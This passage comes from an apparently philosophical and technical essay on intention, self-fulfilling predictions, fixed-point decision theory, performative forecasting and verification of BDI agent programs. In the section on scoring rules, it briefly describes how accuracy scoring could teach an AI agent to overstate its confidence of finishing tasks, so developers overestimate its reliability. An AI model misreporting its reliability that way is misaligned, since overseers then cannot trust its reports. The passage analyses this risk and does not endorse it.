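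Setiya tries to close the gap by arguing that it is irrational to have false beliefs about one's own intentions in such a case. Bratman and Brunero both argue that the gap remains. The traveller's mistake does look more like a lapse of memory than a failure of reasoning.

Brunero also attacks the assumption behind (1), that people believe they will do whatever they intend. Suppose a man intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen on his porch, but he isn't sure he can. Cognitivists may say that he intends only to try. But suppose he also believes that he can lift it only if he intends to bend his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. He is clearly being incoherent. Yet if he intends only to try, his plan is coherent, because he can try with straight legs, as he did last time, when he failed. Bratman's cyclist raises the same problem, since he must intend to turn left to reach the bookshop,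 but he can try to reach it without intending to turn left.

Brunero concludes that cognitivists face a dilemma. They can admit that people sometimes intend to do things they don't believe they will do, but then their derivation lacks the belief it starts from. Or they can say that such people intend only to try, but then they can't explain why these people have to intend the means. Velleman suggests that "intend" has two senses, one for plans, whose outcome the agent regards as settled, and another for goals, whose outcome remains open. This distinction doesn't help, because the man with the log has to bend his knees whether he has a goal or a plan.

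Brunero then develops a version of cognitivism that relies on a weaker link between intention and belief. He thinks this version is the best available and might show that everyone who violates means-end coherence also has incoherent beliefs. But he denies that the incoherent beliefs explain what is wrong with the intentions. His reasons are that cognitivism seems unable to explain closely related requirements on intentions, and that the norms for beliefs, taken together, give the wrong results about how an agent may rationally become coherent again.

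For example, means-end coherence allows the traveller to intend to buy a ticket, give up the trip, or stop believing that she needs to buy one. But suppose she has excellent evidence that she never gets round to booking flights. The norms for beliefs would then favour giving up the belief that she will travel. If that belief is her intention, she is in the same position as the shy guest and has to abandon the trip, even though she could buy a ticket.

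Marušić and Schwenkler agree that means-end coherence doesn't follow from the norms for beliefs, so these objections don't refute their main claim. An intention could be a belief and still have to satisfy requirements that don't apply to other beliefs.

### Certain but undecided

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft published by the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting that one will act from deciding to act by the question each answers. A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match, or she may decide to lose it. Either way, she ends up with the same view of her future. When she predicts, she answers the question of whether she will lose, which she could ask about anyone, using evidence such as her opponent's skill. When she decides, she answers the question of whether to lose, based on what she thinks would be good about losing.

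Even someone who is certain that she will act may not have settled whether to act. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her they will use it to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but her belief doesn't make her walk. If they want her to walk intentionally, they will have to make her decide to walk, and she will decide because she sees some reason to.

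In another of Hieronymi's examples, a woman is considering adopting a child, and her best friend is confident that she will. She trusts her friend's judgement and says she knows she will do it. But the decision is momentous and she doesn't yet see her reasons in the way her friend expects her to, so she hasn't made it. Mark's belief differs from an intention partly because he dreads what he predicts. The woman may well be happy about what she predicts, and her belief is firm, well founded and about something she would do intentionally, but it still isn't an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler can agree that it isn't, because she bases it on what her friend has told her.

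Many philosophers influenced by Kant think that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints, so people have to set their predictions aside when they decide. Hieronymi disagrees. As the woman comes to see the reasons for adopting, she can become more convinced that her friend's prediction was right. A decision is pointless only when the outcome doesn't depend on it. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of developing an illness and nothing she does can change that, the outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide about it.

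Mark expects to relapse into smoking, although he wants himself not to. He could stay away from smokers, or accept that he will relapse and try to limit the damage. He could also reason like Pierre, a character Hieronymi takes from Stephen White. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. If Mark buys a packet today because he is going to relapse anyway, he has likewise used his prediction as a reason for a decision. Hieronymi thinks Pierre reasons badly, because he tells the secret now for the kind of reasons that he himself thinks would be poor ones for telling it later. She accepts his reasoning in a different version of the case, where he tells the secret now because he would do more harm by telling it later.

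Hieronymi also suggests that people may go straight from their reasons for acting to a view of what they will do, without checking their past record, but only until they are shown to be wrong. Mark has already been shown to be wrong, so on this view he may no longer do this.

### Four tests

An outsider often can't tell which question someone's belief answers, but can check whether the belief plays the roles that Bratman gave to intention. Suppose Mark and Eva are going to a wedding and each has a credence of 0.9 that they will smoke after dinner. Eva has decided to share a cigar with the groom. Mark expects to give in and have a cigarette, as he did at the last two weddings.

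One test is how Eva and Mark respond to a setback. On Friday they learn that the hotel has banned smoking on its terrace. Eva asks whether smoking is allowed in the garden. Mark lowers his credence to 0.6 and is relieved. Similarly, Marušić and Schwenkler say that an agent can respond to difficulties by finding a way to overcome them, while someone who is only predicting has to revise the prediction when the evidence changes. The setback must make smoking harder but not impossible, because if smoking became impossible, Eva would have to revise her belief too.

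Another test is whether they look for means of carrying out the action. Eva buys two cigars and packs some matches. Mark leaves his lighter at home, brings nicotine gum and asks his wife to stay near him. He is planning too, but in order to prove his forecast wrong. Planning around an action indicates an intention to do it only if the plans are meant to bring it about.

An outsider can also see whether Eva and Mark exclude rival options. A friend offers them both a lift home straight after dinner. Eva declines because she would miss the cigar, and Mark gladly accepts. This test can mislead if the agent thinks its action is inevitable. The wired robot, for example, ruled out washing the car without intending to charge. Excluding an option is evidence of an intention only if the agent believes it could have taken that option.

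In the remaining test, a cousin invites them to a card game after dinner, which Eva would enjoy slightly more than the cigar. If she is committed to the cigar, she will decline without reconsidering. Mark has made no decision to keep, so he can join the game and lower his credence that he will have the cigar by however much he thinks the game will distract him.

This last test measures how firm an intention is, but it does not reliably show whether there is one. Eva might have a real intention but give it up easily and accept the invitation. A craving can also be harder to shift than a decision. If someone offered each of them twenty pounds not to smoke, Eva might take the money and Mark might light a cigarette anyway. The offer might hardly change his forecast, because he knows what he is like at weddings. An observer who saw only this would conclude that Mark was the committed one. It is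 therefore safer to use the other tests first to find out whether there is an intention.

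## What happens when predicting an action helps to bring it about?

Mark's forecast that he would smoke at the wedding did little to make him smoke. Other forecasts help to make themselves true. Suppose Lena is wondering whether she will go swimming before work tomorrow. This evening she could pack her bag, set an early alarm and book a lane, and the surer she is that she will go, the likelier she is to bother. Let p be her credence that she will go. She does each of the three things with chance p, independently of the others. If she has done at least two of them, she will go, and otherwise she will stay in bed. The chance that she goes is then:

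f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The first term covers the cases where she does exactly two things, and the second covers the case where she does all three.

A credence p is a fixed point if it is still accurate after we account for its own effect on the outcome, so that f(p) = p. For Lena this equation simplifies to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, which has the solutions 0, 1/2 and 1.

Suppose her credence that she will go is 0.6. Her chance of going is then 0.648. If she notices this and raises her credence to 0.648, her chance rises to about 0.716. Further corrections take her to 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972, and she is soon almost certain to go. If she starts from 0.4, the same corrections take her down to 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197, until she is almost certain to stay in bed. At exactly 1/2 she has nothing to correct, but a small disturbance would start her moving towards 0 or 1. The fixed points at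 0 and 1 are attracting, because nearby credences move towards them, and the one at 1/2 is repelling.

If Lena is certain that she will go, she goes, and if she is certain that she won't, she doesn't. Either belief would be accurate, so she can't choose between them by their accuracy. She needs another reason to choose, such as wanting a swim. Velleman's theory of intention introduces a desire at this point.

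An attracting fixed point also has some of the stability of a commitment. If Lena is certain that she will go and a bad weather forecast lowers her credence to 0.7, her credence climbs back to 1. But if a friend teases her about never getting up and her credence drops to 0.45, she ends up staying in bed. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, she could not drop the goal for that reason, since she believes neither that she has had her swim nor that she never will. Mark could have a curve of the same shape for his relapse, if expecting to smoke made him careless about avoiding smokers. His credence would be just as stable as Lena's, but he still wouldn't intend to smoke.

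### How much steam does a plan have?

In *Steam*, Abram Demski (2022) tries to describe what a plan gains as someone moves from toying with an idea to working on it full time. He calls this steam, and his simplest model of it is the agent's credence that it will carry out the plan. A plan therefore gains steam when the agent sees evidence that it will follow through. For example, someone who resists a cookie gets evidence that she is the sort of person who resists cookies, and perhaps weak evidence that she will exercise too.

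Demski illustrates a plan without steam with an agent that is good at puzzles but doesn't think it is. The agent avoids puzzles when it can get what it wants another way, gives up early because it doesn't expect more effort to help, and would bet against itself. For most purposes, this makes it bad at puzzles. An agent that knows it is good at them but expects its later self to give up will do little better. Demski suggests that willpower may be mostly a matter of trusting oneself not to give up.

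The example convincingly describes a low fixed point. But as a model of commitment, credence has the same problem as the simplest form of cognitivism, because Mark's high credence that he will relapse would give the relapse plenty of steam. In Demski's more sophisticated model, steam is the force that changes the probabilities of actions, such as the time and attention an agent spends on a plan. This model would distinguish Mark from someone who intends to relapse, because Mark spends his effort on making the relapse less likely. Demski describes the whole idea as speculative and informal.

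### Choosing among accurate beliefs

Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for fixed-point decision theory, builds a decision theory on the choice between fixed points. The agent starts with a map from the credences it could have to the chances that would result, like Lena's f but covering everything it has views about. Its credences must satisfy an epistemic constraint, that they are a fixed point of the map, and an instrumental constraint, that no other fixed point has a higher expected utility. Suppose Lena values a swim at 10 and a morning in bed at 4. The fixed points 0, 1/2 and 1 then have expected utilities of 4, 7 and 10, so she becomes certain that she will go, and she goes.

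Some maps have no fixed point. If a contrary teenager will certainly tidy his room when his credence that he will is below 1/2, and certainly won't otherwise, no credence he could have would be accurate. Demski excludes such cases by requiring the map to be continuous. If the teenager's chance of tidying instead fell steeply but continuously as his credence passed 1/2, the map would have a fixed point close to 1/2.

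The theory needs no separate account of actions. A designer could wire a robot's motor to run if the robot is confident enough that the motor will run. For that robot, choosing how confident to be that the motor will run is the same as deciding whether to run it. Rae Langton doubted that people could form self-fulfilling beliefs this way, but a programmer could build an agent that did.

Demski himself is pessimistic about the theory, because the agent would have to learn its map from experience, and it can't see what would have happened if its credences had been different. Suppose Lena gives equal weight to two hypotheses about herself: the true curve, and a false one on which her chance of going is always half her credence. Averaging them gives a map whose only fixed point is 0, so she becomes certain that she won't go, and she stays in bed. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one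 loses no credibility, and she could stay in bed every morning without discovering that she was able to get up.

An attracting fixed point should be easier to learn than a repelling one. If Lena's credence is close to 1, her actual chance of going is even closer, so hypotheses that push her credence upwards keep turning out better than those that don't. Near a repelling point, the evidence pushes the agent away. Which points attract depends on how the agent's credences control its actions. A review posted with *FixDT* compares two ways of wiring a switch:

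f(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)·∛(2x − 1)

f(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)·(2x − 1)³

Here x is the agent's credence that the switch will go up. Both curves have fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. With the cube root, a credence of 0.6 produces a chance of about 0.79, so 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points and the agent can learn to work the switch. With the cube, the same credence produces a chance of 0.504, and the agent drifts towards treating the switch as a coin toss. The reviewer then imagines an agent with two switches, one it controls and one that is random, and sketches an argument that with the cube root the agent would learn which is which. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with allowing only attracting fixed points. Demski worries that the attracting ones may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

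### Paying for accurate forecasts

Someone who wants to know whether Lena will go could pay a forecaster to predict it. A strictly proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome expects the best score only if she reports her true credence. For example, the quadratic rule gives a forecast of probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

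Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that these rules stop rewarding honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that Lena will enter a swimming race. Lena reads it and finds it encouraging, so her chance of entering is 0.6 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 0.8. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, her expected penalty is:

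0.8 × (0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.8)² = 0.16

If she publishes 0.95 instead, Lena's chance rises to 0.8375, and the expected penalty is:

0.8375 × (0.05)² + 0.1625 × (0.95)² ≈ 0.149

The forecaster does better by exaggerating. Her forecast is now more than 11 percentage points too high, but it has made Lena more predictable, and this rule rewards that more than it penalizes the lost accuracy. In this example, 0.95 is the best report.

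Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the forecast could influence the outcome in a way that makes a different report better, even though the influence is weak and there is no other fixed point. They also prove that for an influence drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, with probability 1 no intermediate report is both optimal and a fixed point. Lena's decision about the morning swim avoids this problem because its outer fixed points are at 0 and 1, where the forecaster gets a perfect score. But the quadratic rule gives both the same score, so it would not help her choose between them.

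With only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence them can build a rule that keeps the best report as close to accurate as she likes, but the stakes become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues mention paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, some error always remains whatever the rule, and for weak influences it is at least proportional to the strength of the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated influences and the quadratic rule. Over 948 runs, the straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best report and the five true probabilities averaged 0.10.

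The same problem could arise if a developer asks an agent how likely it is to finish a task and scores the answer for accuracy. If people give the agent more help when it sounds confident, its answer affects the outcome. The scoring, though meant to keep the agent honest, might then teach it to say 95 per cent about tasks it finishes 84 per cent of the time, and the developer would overestimate its reliability.

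Oesterheld and colleagues propose instead that the forecaster treat the current chances as given, report them, see how the report changes them, and report again. Lena did this when she went from 0.6 to 0.648. Under suitable conditions, the procedure ends at a fixed point, so the final report is honest. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts. They think the procedure could make an AI forecaster safer, since the forecaster would not be steering the world towards any outcome to improve its score. For someone making up her own mind, this lack of steering is a drawback, because whether Lena swims would depend on her mood when she first thought about it.

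### Predictions that move the body

According to active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, all bodily movement works by self-fulfilling prediction. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that the higher levels of the motor system send predictions about proprioception, the sense of how one's body is positioned, rather than orders to the muscles. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) compares these predictions to the set points of a feedback loop. If a thermostat's set point is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the heating comes on until the room reaches 20. Similarly, reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem move the limb until it reaches the predicted position.

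Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues that this also requires the brain to misrepresent what the body is doing. Suppose someone is about to pick up a pencil. Her brain predicts the sensations of a hand moving towards it, but her senses indicate that her hand is still lying on the table. The mismatch produces a prediction error. Her brain could remove the error by revising the prediction, but then she would correctly represent her hand as still and would not move it. Or it could keep the prediction and let her reflexes make it true.

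What the brain does depends on precision, the theory's term for how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. In the rubber-hand illusion, people watch someone stroke a rubber hand while they feel the same strokes on their own hidden hand. Many come to feel that their hand is where the rubber one is, because the brain treats sight as more precise than proprioception. To start a movement, the brain has to reduce the precision it assigns to the evidence that the hand is not moving. Wiese concludes that if active inference is right, people can act only because their brains systematically misrepresent how reliable their senses are. He thinks this also explains why someone can imagine a movement without making it. The brain predicts the movement in both cases, but it reduces the precision of the contrary evidence only when the person acts. He argues that the theory is supported by its ability to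 explain some otherwise puzzling findings, such as those from self-tickling experiments.

A 2013 review, *Reflections on agranular architecture*, calls these predictions motor intentions rather than "commands" because they don't specify the forces of individual muscles. They have little in common with Bratman's intention to fly home on Sunday. They concern the next moment, are usually unconscious, and don't lead anyone to look for a cab or turn down another invitation. Active inference therefore gives cognitivists little support. Lena's brain may start each stroke by predicting it, but it doesn't follow that her intention to swim tomorrow is a belief that she will.

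Psychologists normally explain action by two kinds of state, beliefs about what is probable and desires about what is valuable. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) doubt that prediction alone can replace both. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) applies their objection to movement. A prediction with high precision can work as a goal, because the brain acts to fulfil it, and one with low precision can work as a belief, because sensory input corrects it. But the same prediction can't be both at the same time. A speaker moving her tongue needs to represent both where it is and where it should go, and people do monitor and correct their movements while making them.

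Some supporters respond by putting the missing states into the model. *Flexible intentions* (2023) describes a model that keeps a belief about the present state of the body and the world. The model computes its intentions separately, as predictions of target states that then act on that belief. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He models desire as a chain of inferences that begins with the agent's feelings and ends with its confidence in particular courses of action.

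These replies suggest that the disagreement is partly about names. A state in a model functions as a desire if the agent never revises it in light of evidence and always acts to make it true. A state that picks out a target and guides movement towards it until the agent gets there has some of the functions of an intention. Designers may call all of these states predictions, so an outsider who wants to find the agent's goals has to look at how each state behaves.

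### A goal as a stubborn belief

*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026), an essay that combines active inference with FixDT, gives an example of what happens if a goal is simply a belief held at an artificially high credence. A runner may or may not train this month for a race next month. Her credence that she will win is 0.36 if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't, and her credence that she will train is 0.25. Her overall credence that she will win is therefore:

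0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

She wants to win, so she fixes this last number at 0.28. To make her beliefs consistent again without changing what she thinks training achieves, she has to raise her credence that she will train to 0.75. Since that credence is self-fulfilling, she becomes much more likely to train. But if she wants to win and has no reason not to train, she should be certain to train, and she would be only if she had fixed the number at exactly 0.36. If she fixed it any higher, even certainty that she will train would not make her beliefs consistent, and she would have to adopt a false belief, for example about how much training helps.

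The essay proposes treating a goal as a gentle upward pull on a credence, with evidence holding the other credences in place. Evidence doesn't hold the credence about training in place, because any value it takes will come true, so even a weak pull can carry it close to 1. The essay acknowledges that such an agent might get stuck, as Lena's curve shows. Suppose she is sure that she won't swim, and that her desire adds 0.05 each time she corrects her credence. Her credence that she will swim settles at about 0.06, where the evidence pulls it down as fast as the desire pulls it up. If her desire added 0.1, her credence would slowly climb past 1/2 and she would end up certain that she will go. FixDT would take her straight to the best fixed point however weak her desire was, but she would first have to find all the fixed points.

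Skewing beliefs towards success can also fail when other people know about it. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. The executives tell the reporters to forecast 10 per cent fewer than they expect, hoping to prevent some. But viewers may find out and add the 10 per cent back. Ben could likewise discount Ann's stated chances of turning up if he learned that she always overstated them to motivate herself.

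### Plans that feel like predictions

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes something similar in his own mind. On rare occasions when he can't get out of bed, he finds the place in his mind that holds his next movement, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets it happen. He says the image feels like a prediction that he will get up in a few seconds. But he insists that he isn't trying to believe this more strongly than experience warrants, or using a self-fulfilling prophecy. He regards the image as a plan because it controls his movements, and he advises readers not to trust the feeling that it is a prediction.

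Yudkowsky rejects active inference as a general theory. He thinks the human brain happens to reuse some of its predictive machinery to control movement, and that we can't infer anything about planning in general from this. The chess computer Deep Blue kept its predictions entirely separate from its planning, and it worked well.

Deep Blue does show that a planner need not choose its moves by predicting them, and Van Zee and colleagues make a similar separation with their two databases. But Yudkowsky is reporting what he notices in his own mind, which he doubts many readers can copy, and his report is not a technical solution to the problem of self-prediction. Even if Lena's plan to swim is separate from her credence that she will swim, she still needs that credence to decide whether to arrange an early meeting. If it affects whether she packs her bag, she has the same three fixed points as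 before.

### Why a certain agent may never start

An agent that is sure it will do something may see no need to do it now. Demski calls this the procrastination paradox. Suppose Lena has to send in a form with no deadline. On Monday she is certain she will send it eventually and would rather do it tomorrow, so she puts it off. On Tuesday she reasons the same way, and she could go on like this forever. Her belief would then be false, but nothing that happened by any given day would prove it false. Unlike Dudley, which dropped its plan in the Little Nell problem, Lena keeps her plan but never carries it out.

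Certainty causes the trouble because it makes delay seem harmless. Suppose sending the form is worth 100 units to Lena, and sending it today is 5 units more unpleasant than sending it tomorrow. If she is certain that she will send it whatever she does today, she gains 5 units by waiting and loses nothing. If she thinks that waiting would lower her chance of ever sending it from 1 to 0.9, she would lose 10 units on average by waiting, which is more than the 5 she would gain, so she should send the form today. Some doubt about herself therefore helps Lena, as it helped the forgetful man with his bills.

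Demski suggests informally that agents avoid the paradox because a plan has limited "steam" and loses some each time the agent puts it off, so the agent can't count on carrying it out later. Another remedy is to give the intention a date. If Lena intends to send the form on Friday, she can't put it off that day without giving up the intention, and anyone checking can see whether she has kept it. But she can still replace Friday with Saturday, and a database that accepts every new entry from its planner would let her. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger avoided the paradox only by assuming that agents don't put things off for ever.

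### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows what it will do can also misjudge the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. To compare the two, however, it has to work out what it would get in each case. If it is already certain that it won't take the ten, its credence in taking it is 0. The usual formula for the probability of a result B given an action A then breaks down:

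P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

A program that reasons by logical proof can choose the worse of two options. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it takes the five. "I take the ten" is then false, and in standard logic a conditional with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. So "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the five, I get five". Löb's theorem implies that a program that searches for long enough will find a proof of these two statements together, and so it takes the five. Further thought would not help, because the proof contains no mistake.

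Like Lena's certainty that she will stay in bed, the program's belief that the ten is worthless is accurate only because the program acts on it. FixDT compares being certain of taking the five with being certain of taking the ten, and the second is worth more. This seems to avoid the problem, but only if the agent's map is correct about what would happen if the agent were certain of taking the ten, which it may never have learned. *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* also objects that FixDT still picks the option with the highest utility, and that this step brings back the five-and-ten problem.

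One remedy is to keep the agent from ever being completely certain what it will do, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this makes the probabilities defined without making them sensible. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning at the time. If that is why it keeps going left, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

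They also consider making the agent try each action occasionally, for example with a rule that it must do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The agent would then sometimes take the ten and find out what it was worth. But doing something unpredictably can have different results from making it a habit. Suppose an agent applies for work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but an agent that stole routinely would not get the job. The rule also means that nobody can rely on the agent completely, since it breaks its pattern whenever it is too sure of what it will do, and the interviewer would see this in the code.

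People make this choice easily. Someone who knows she will take the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five, which is a strange way to imagine taking it, but she still takes the ten. Bobby would too, because its strong beliefs cover every branch of the tree, including those it expects not to follow, but its designer gave it that tree. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the problem looks easy from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, while the agent has to make that separation itself.

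### Can someone have a credence about a choice she is still making?

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that a deliberating agent has no credence about which option it will choose. If they are right, Lena has no p while she is making up her mind, and the agent with the two bills has no probability of 0 to divide by.

One argument for their view starts from the usual way to measure someone's credence, which is to find the odds at which she would bet. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to have lunch with Ben, and someone offers her a ticket that pays fifty pounds if she goes. She might value the ticket at nearly fifty pounds, because once she owned it she would go to collect the money. The price would reflect how the ticket changed her plans, not how likely she had been to go without it.

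The argument shows that a large bet is a poor measure of Ann's credence, because the bet can affect her choice, but it doesn't show that she has no credence to measure. A bet of a few pence would hardly affect her choice. Her other plans are also evidence of her credence. If she asks the waiter at another restaurant to keep a table for her until noon, she presumably thinks there is some chance that she won't be at lunch with Ben. Hieronymi's example of the woman considering adoption is an even harder case for Levi and Spohn, since she says she knows that she will adopt but has not yet decided to.

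Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to think designers can't just adopt the rule for artificial agents. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent that knows its own code and its situation is certain of its own action, even before it has finished deliberating. A more realistic agent wouldn't deduce everything that follows from what it knows, but it could still deduce its own action, and the designer would have to prevent this. Making the agent act differently when it is too sure of its action is an attempt to do so. But this only prevents certainty, and the agent still has a credence about what it will do.

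Levi and Spohn do seem right on a narrower point, that Lena can't decide whether to swim by first finding out how likely she is to do so and then treating the answer as a fact about tomorrow, like the pool's opening hours. The answer changes as she decides, and FixDT allows for this by making the choice of credence the decision itself. So if Ben asks Ann how likely she is to come while she is still making up her mind, she may be able to give him a probability, but it will tell him little about what she will have decided by noon. If he offers her fifty pounds to come, the offer may itself determine her decision.

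## How can an agent program be proved to keep its commitments?

Ben has to judge Ann's commitments by what she says and does, but a robot's manufacturer may be able to inspect its program, find the list of things the robot has decided to do, and work out what would make it remove one. This is possible for BDI agents, programs built around explicit stores of beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions.

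### A stack of unfinished plans

AgentSpeak is one of the best-known languages for programming such agents. The programmer writes a library of plans in advance, and each plan has a triggering event, a condition the agent must believe, and a list of steps:

event : condition ← steps

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), use the example of an agent that wants to quench her thirst. Two of her plans might be:

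!quench_thirst : have_money ← !buy_soda ; drink

!buy_soda : shop_open ← walk_to_shop ; take_can ; pay

The exclamation mark indicates a goal. When the agent gets the goal of quenching her thirst, she looks for plans with that trigger, checks their conditions against her beliefs, and puts the steps of one suitable plan in her store of intentions. Its first step is another goal, which triggers the plan for buying soda, and she puts that plan on top of the one she already has. She works on the top plan until it is finished, then removes it and returns to the one underneath. When she reaches the shop, the stack looks like this:

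take_can ; pay

drink

This stack is her intention. It shows what she still has to do, and it is partial, like Bratman's plans, because she didn't have to choose how to get a drink until she reached that step.

Suppose the soda has sold out, so she can't take a can and her intention is blocked. According to Sardina and Padgham, AgentSpeak lets an agent drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step. So she might give up on quenching her thirst, even though the shop has bottled water. If she were Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, she would have to keep that goal, because she doesn't believe that she has quenched her thirst or that quenching it is impossible.

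The stack contains tasks but no description of the result they are meant to achieve. If a friend gave the agent a glass of water on the way to the shop, she would still walk there, because she could not tell from the stack that she already had what she wanted.

### Goals that outlast a failed plan

An earlier language called CAN deals with this by giving a goal three parts:

Goal(success, program, failure)

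The agent runs the program to bring about the success condition. If the program ends or gets stuck before the agent believes that condition holds, the agent runs the program again. It gives up only if it comes to believe the failure condition, for example that the shop has closed down. Sardina and Padgham object that an agent that wants a soda only because it is thirsty might wait indefinitely for a delivery while standing next to water.

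In the language CANPLAN2, an agent restarts a stuck goal only if restarting gives it something different to try. Otherwise, the agent looks for another way to achieve the goal that the stuck one was serving. The thirsty agent has no other way to get soda, so it goes back to the goal of quenching its thirst and buys water. If the shop had no water either, the agent would keep its current plan and wait.

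In each cycle, the agent carries out one step of an intention, takes in any new information, and removes the goals it now believes achieved or failed. Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent that starts with no such goals will have none at the end of any cycle. They also prove that the agent drops a goal only when it believes that the goal, or a higher goal it served, has succeeded or failed; when the goal is stuck and there is another way to achieve a higher goal; or when the goal belongs to a higher goal that the agent pursues only with a complete plan worked out in advance, and no such plan exists.

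These theorems hold for every program in the language, so nobody has to prove them again for each robot. However, they depend on failure conditions that the programmer writes. "There is a concert tonight" would be a legitimate failure condition, so the theorems have the same weakness as Cohen and Levesque's relativised goals, which leave the condition q unspecified. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that an agent may also keep retrying a plan that it can always carry out but never works. The agent doesn't check new goals for conflicts with the ones it has, so it lacks the filter that Bratman and colleagues proposed. The theorems also don't establish whether a particular agent will ever achieve its goal, such as getting a drink.

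### Checking Bobby by hand

Model checking can determine whether a particular program has a given property. A model checker works through every state the program can reach, whereas a tester runs the program many times and observes what happens. If a run violates the property, the model checker outputs that run as a counterexample. This exhaustive search requires the number of different states to be finite.

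Suppose someone tells Bobby, the household robot, to get milk. It tries the corner shop first. If the shop has sold out, Bobby goes to the supermarket, and if that has sold out too, it concludes that it can't get milk. The program has four states:

| State | Intends to get milk? | Relevant belief | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | Yes | None | Success, Supermarket |
| Supermarket | Yes | None | Success, No milk |
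| Success | No | It has milk | Success |
| No milk | No | Milk is unobtainable | No milk |

The owner wants to know whether Bobby, whenever it intends to get milk, will later believe either that it has milk or that it can't get any:

□( INTEND(milk) → ◇( BEL(milk) ∨ BEL(no_milk) ) )

Here □ means "at every point of every run" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". A run would break this property only if it passed through a state in which Bobby intends to get milk and then never reached Success or No milk. It would have to remain for ever in the other two states, Corner shop and Supermarket. Bobby can go from Corner shop to Supermarket but can't stay there or go back, so no such run exists and the property holds.

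Suppose the programmer forgot to write a plan for when the corner shop has no milk, and Bobby drops blocked intentions, as an AgentSpeak agent may. From Corner shop, Bobby can now go to Success or to a new state, Idle, where it has no intention and neither belief, and where it stays forever. If we cross out Success, Bobby can still go from Corner shop to Idle, so the property fails. The programmer can see from this run which plan is missing.

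The property is not quite the same as commitment, however. If Bobby waited by the empty shelf, possibly for ever, it would violate the property without ever giving up its intention. And if Bobby dropped its intention but its owner always came home with milk, it would satisfy the property, because it would later believe that there was milk. To require Bobby to keep the intention, we need Rao and Georgeff's "until", which allows the first statement to stay true for ever if the second never becomes true:

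□( INTEND(milk) → ( INTEND(milk) U ( BEL(milk) ∨ BEL(no_milk) ) ) )

| What Bobby does when the corner shop has no milk | Does it always reach one of the two beliefs? | Does it keep the intention until then? |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the supermarket, then concludes that it can't get milk | Yes | Yes |
| Drops the intention and does nothing | No | No |
| Waits by the shelf, possibly for ever | No | Yes |
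| Drops the intention, but its owner always brings milk home | Yes | No |

An owner who wants both can use a stricter "until", which also requires the second statement to become true at some point. Only the Bobby that tries the supermarket satisfies this stricter version.

### What do "believes" and "intends" refer to?

We could check Bobby because the table listed its intention and beliefs in each state. The logics of commitment define intentions and beliefs differently. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, Nora believes whatever is true in a certain set of endless histories, but we can't find those histories by inspecting a program. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, therefore requires a theory of agency to be interpretable in terms of a concrete model of computation. Otherwise, he argues, we can't claim that the theory describes real systems.

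*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines belief, goal and intention by what its checker finds in the running program. An agent believes a statement if the statement follows from its store of beliefs under the programming language's inference rules. It has a goal if the goal is in its store of goals. It intends that goal if it has also selected a plan that can achieve it.

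Unlike Nora, an agent under these definitions doesn't automatically believe every logical truth, because it believes only what its program can derive. But the definition of intention is narrower than Cohen and Levesque's, which doesn't require a plan. Under the checker's definition, Nora would have the goal of getting a filling, but she wouldn't intend to get one until she had selected a plan.

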